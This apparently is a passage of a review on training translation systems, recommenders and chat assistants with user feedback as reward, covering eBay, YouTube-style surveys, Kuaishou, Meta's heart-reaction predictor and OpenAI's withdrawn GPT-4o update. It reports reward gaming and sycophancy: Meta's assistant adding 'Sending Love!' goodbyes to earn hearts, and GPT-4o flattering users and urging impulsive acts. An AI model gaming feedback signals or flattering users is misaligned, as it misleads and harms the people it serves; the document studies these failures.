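| Random values in place of the ratings | 28.2 |
| Star ratings plus a regression estimator | 28.4 |
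| Treating eBay's five-star translations as correct | 34.4 |
| Treating a random selection of the same size as correct | 34.2 |
| Treating all of eBay's rated translations as correct | 34.5 |

Using the users' star ratings as a reward worked no better than using random numbers. Training an estimator to predict the ratings by regression didn't solve the problem. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the users' ratings, while the same kind of network reached 0.88 when the researchers fitted it to automatic scores without human noise. Training with the estimator raised the predicted reward from 53.9 to 55.4 without improving the translations, because the estimator overrated translations with serious mistakes. This is a small example of the divergence that Gao and colleagues measured with a trusted reward.

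The large gains in the table came from imitating translations that eBay's existing system produced. Imitating only those with five stars was not significantly better than imitating a random selection, so the new system benefited from seeing product titles and hardly at all from the feedback.

Search behaviour was more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the researchers stored both the search and the title, and rewarded words in a translation that also appeared in the search. For example, a user searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title in which the system had translated "lock" as "cerradura". The reward favours "candado", the user's own word. Training with this reward raised BLEU by only 0.1 points compared with imitating the same log without it, but the share of search words that appeared in the titles rose from 63%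 to 68%. The second gain is partly by design, since the reward counts those words. The researchers also had to keep training the system to imitate the logged translations, because otherwise it would have learned to output only search words.

A rule applied to users' behaviour produced a slightly better reward than their star ratings of the translations. This doesn't make star ratings useless in general. In their controlled study of 800 translations, Kreutzer and colleagues attributed the eBay result to unreliable ratings, because the same methods had worked on product titles with simulated ratings.

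Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Surveys Without Questions*, used clicks to estimate customers' ratings of their visits to a website, without training on any survey answers. The estimates predicted purchases better than the customers' own survey ratings did. But clicks may reveal an intention to buy even if the visit was unpleasant, so this is weaker evidence about satisfaction.

User behaviour can also be ambiguous. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied AI overviews, the generated summaries above search results. Someone who reads an overview and then spends more than 30 seconds on one of the listed pages may be looking for something the overview left out, or the overview may have made them curious about a related subject. The researchers collected pop-up ratings for 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine,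 and trained a language model to interpret each piece of behaviour in context before predicting the rating. The model predicted satisfaction better than the earlier methods they compared it with. They used reinforcement learning to improve this model, but did not train a search engine on its predictions.

### What a live test measures

The eBay researchers tested their systems on stored data, so no user saw the new translations. In a live test, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or new system and compares their behaviour. Both groups then contain about the same mix of people who often give feedback and people who never do, so a difference larger than expected by chance is an effect of the change. If the company changed several things at once, the difference is their combined effect.

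A live test still counts only the reactions that users choose to give. If only pleased users send a positive reaction,

$$P(\text{reaction}) = P(\text{pleased}) \times P(\text{reaction}\mid\text{pleased})$$

and a new system can raise either factor. It can please more people, or it can prompt people who were already pleased to show it. The count of reactions is the same in both cases. Random assignment doesn't help here, because the new system itself changes who responds.

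Even an accurate measure of users' pleasure does not always capture what they value. A person can enjoy a reassuring answer and later wish the assistant had told her the truth. To detect such regret, a company would have to follow the same users for longer or compare their reactions with something else they care about.

### Filling in missing survey answers

Christakopoulou and colleagues set out to improve a recommender that used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more probable the more reward follows it. The reward was engagement, such as the time users spent on an item. But in over two million interactions with survey answers, users who had finished the same proportion of an item often rated it very differently.

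The researchers therefore added a second output to the recommender's network to predict the probability *p* that the user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5. The network bases this prediction on the user's history and on the item, including the time the user spent on it. Low ratings were rare, so the researchers gave them more weight during fitting. Counting each low rating three to five times as much as a high one worked best. They then rescaled the predictions to match the true proportions of high and low ratings, and left the predictions out of the reward until this part of the network had learned enough.

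The new reward multiplies engagement by a factor that depends on *p*. When the factor was *p* itself, users spent less time on unsatisfying items but not significantly more on satisfying ones. Setting the reward to zero unless *p* exceeded 0.75 worked better. Suppose a user watches one video for ten minutes with *p* = 0.6 and another for seven minutes with *p* = 0.8. Multiplying by *p* gives 6 and 5.6, so the first video still has the higher reward. With the threshold, the first video's reward is 0, so the second has the higher reward.

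The researchers compared this recommender with the engagement-only version in a live test that ran for more than a month:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Engagement that a separate model rated as satisfying | +0.23% |
| Engagement that the separate model rated as unsatisfying | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
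| Dismissals of recommended items | −3.03% |

Because survey answers were rare, the researchers relied mainly on the two rows about engagement, which come from another model that predicts survey answers. That model differs in inputs and design from the one that supplied the reward, but two models of the same surveys can share the bias of the people who answer them. The falls in dislikes and dismissals are better evidence, because the researchers used neither to train the satisfaction predictor. All the effects are small, perhaps partly because this recommender was one of several systems that nominated candidates, and a further model chose which ones to show.

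The old version used engagement alone, so the test shows that adding predicted satisfaction to the reward helps, but not that predictions work better than the actual survey answers. The researchers say that adding only the survey answers is ineffective because there are so few of them, but they give no figures for a run that did this. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same live test with the same results, so this later paper adds no independent evidence.

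They also compared regression with classification in live tests, the kind of comparison that the Mario study lacked. Predicting the number of stars worked less well than predicting whether the user would be satisfied. However, they suspect that classification had an advantage because its loss was closer to the one behind their main live measure.

Li, He and colleagues at Kuaishou avoided a separate predicted reward. They criticise systems that use one for adapting too slowly to new questionnaire answers, although Christakopoulou and colleagues trained their predictor and recommender together, on interactions less than a day old. The Kuaishou system learns from questionnaires with a separate set of parameters, so that the far more numerous clicks and viewing times don't swamp the answers. A pairwise loss then shifts the main ranking towards videos that users called satisfying. On stored questionnaire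 data, the system put a satisfying video first in 48% of cases in one setting and 51% in another, compared with 45% in both for the researchers' own reconstruction of a network that fills in missing ratings.

In a seven-day live test on 5.1% of the platform's traffic, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Viewing time rose by about 0.5%. The old system lacked both the questionnaire data and the additional network components, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the questionnaires. The two live tests don't establish which company's approach is better, since they ran on different platforms against different baselines.

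The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. Li, He and colleagues chose this rule so that answers would reflect real viewing. But users who dislike a video enough to swipe away at once never see the questionnaire, so their dissatisfaction doesn't enter the data.

### Hearts for a chat assistant

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a chat assistant on the predicted chance that a user would react to a message with a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to come back. A 10 percentage point higher rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up reactions. This is a correlation, and people who like the assistant from the start may both send more hearts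 and return.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier on a million messages, labelling each message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. Most of the zeros come from people who didn't react at all, many of whom may have been satisfied. To give the classifier enough positive examples, the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data from about 0.1% to 10%.

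They first checked the predictor against ten earlier versions of the assistant. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, though the published plot omits the numbers. None of these versions had trained directly on the predictor's scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the predictor remains accurate once an assistant optimises against it.

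Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant. All three received rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, from reward models fitted to expert judgements. They differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, each version repeatedly wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward, under a KL penalty.

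In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. The starting rate was about 0.1%, so a 28% rise means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. If each version handled only a million prompts and the hearts were independent, the standard error of these gains would be about 5 percentage points. The 28% gain is therefore clearly real, while the 9.7% gain is about two standard errors from zero.

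The researchers read the answers and found that the assistant had become more cheerful. When they gave predicted hearts too much weight, it began to end its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often send a heart as they close a conversation, which is probably why the predictor associated farewells with hearts. Suppose that a correct answer about a tax form pleases 80% of users, of whom one in 2,000 sends a heart, and a warm goodbye pleases 50%, of whom one in 250 does. The goodbye earns five times as many hearts, so even a predictor that estimates both rates perfectly would train the assistant to say goodbye.

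The predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when the assistant turns them down. Using a simple safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

That worked only in part. Safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights, and helpfulness scores fell more at the higher one. In their introduction, Han and colleagues write that hearts rose by up to 28% while the assistant maintained helpfulness and safety, but the version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness. They consider the lower weight a better balance. A reward model produced the helpfulness scores, so they don't show how much worse the answers seemed to users.

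### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened "the influence of our primary reward signal". According to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, the company also said that its efforts to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data may have contributed to the flattery.

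*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, says OpenAI identified overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the cause. OpenAI was more cautious and left open how much each change contributed. The update presumably used predicted feedback, with a model fitted to the thumbs ratings as Meta did with hearts, because reinforcement learning needs rewards for new answers that no user has rated.

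An invented example shows why the causes are hard to separate. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.1 less than an honest one on the primary reward but 0.4 more on predicted thumbs. If the thumbs have a weight of 0.2, flattery gains 0.08 and loses 0.1, so the honest answer still scores higher overall. Raising the weight to 0.3 puts the flattering answer ahead. Leaving it at 0.2 but weakening the primary reward by 30% has the same effect, because flattery then loses only 0.07. To identify the cause, outsiders would need the actual weights and the results of training runs with each change made alone.

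OpenAI had tested the update on users before the full release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of the company's testers felt the model was slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for flattery, and the company went ahead because users in A/B tests rated the model well. If those ratings measured the same immediate approval as the new reward, a flattering model would have passed the test for the same reason it did well in training. OpenAI also conceded in its first statement that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which a short test of immediate reactions can't measure.
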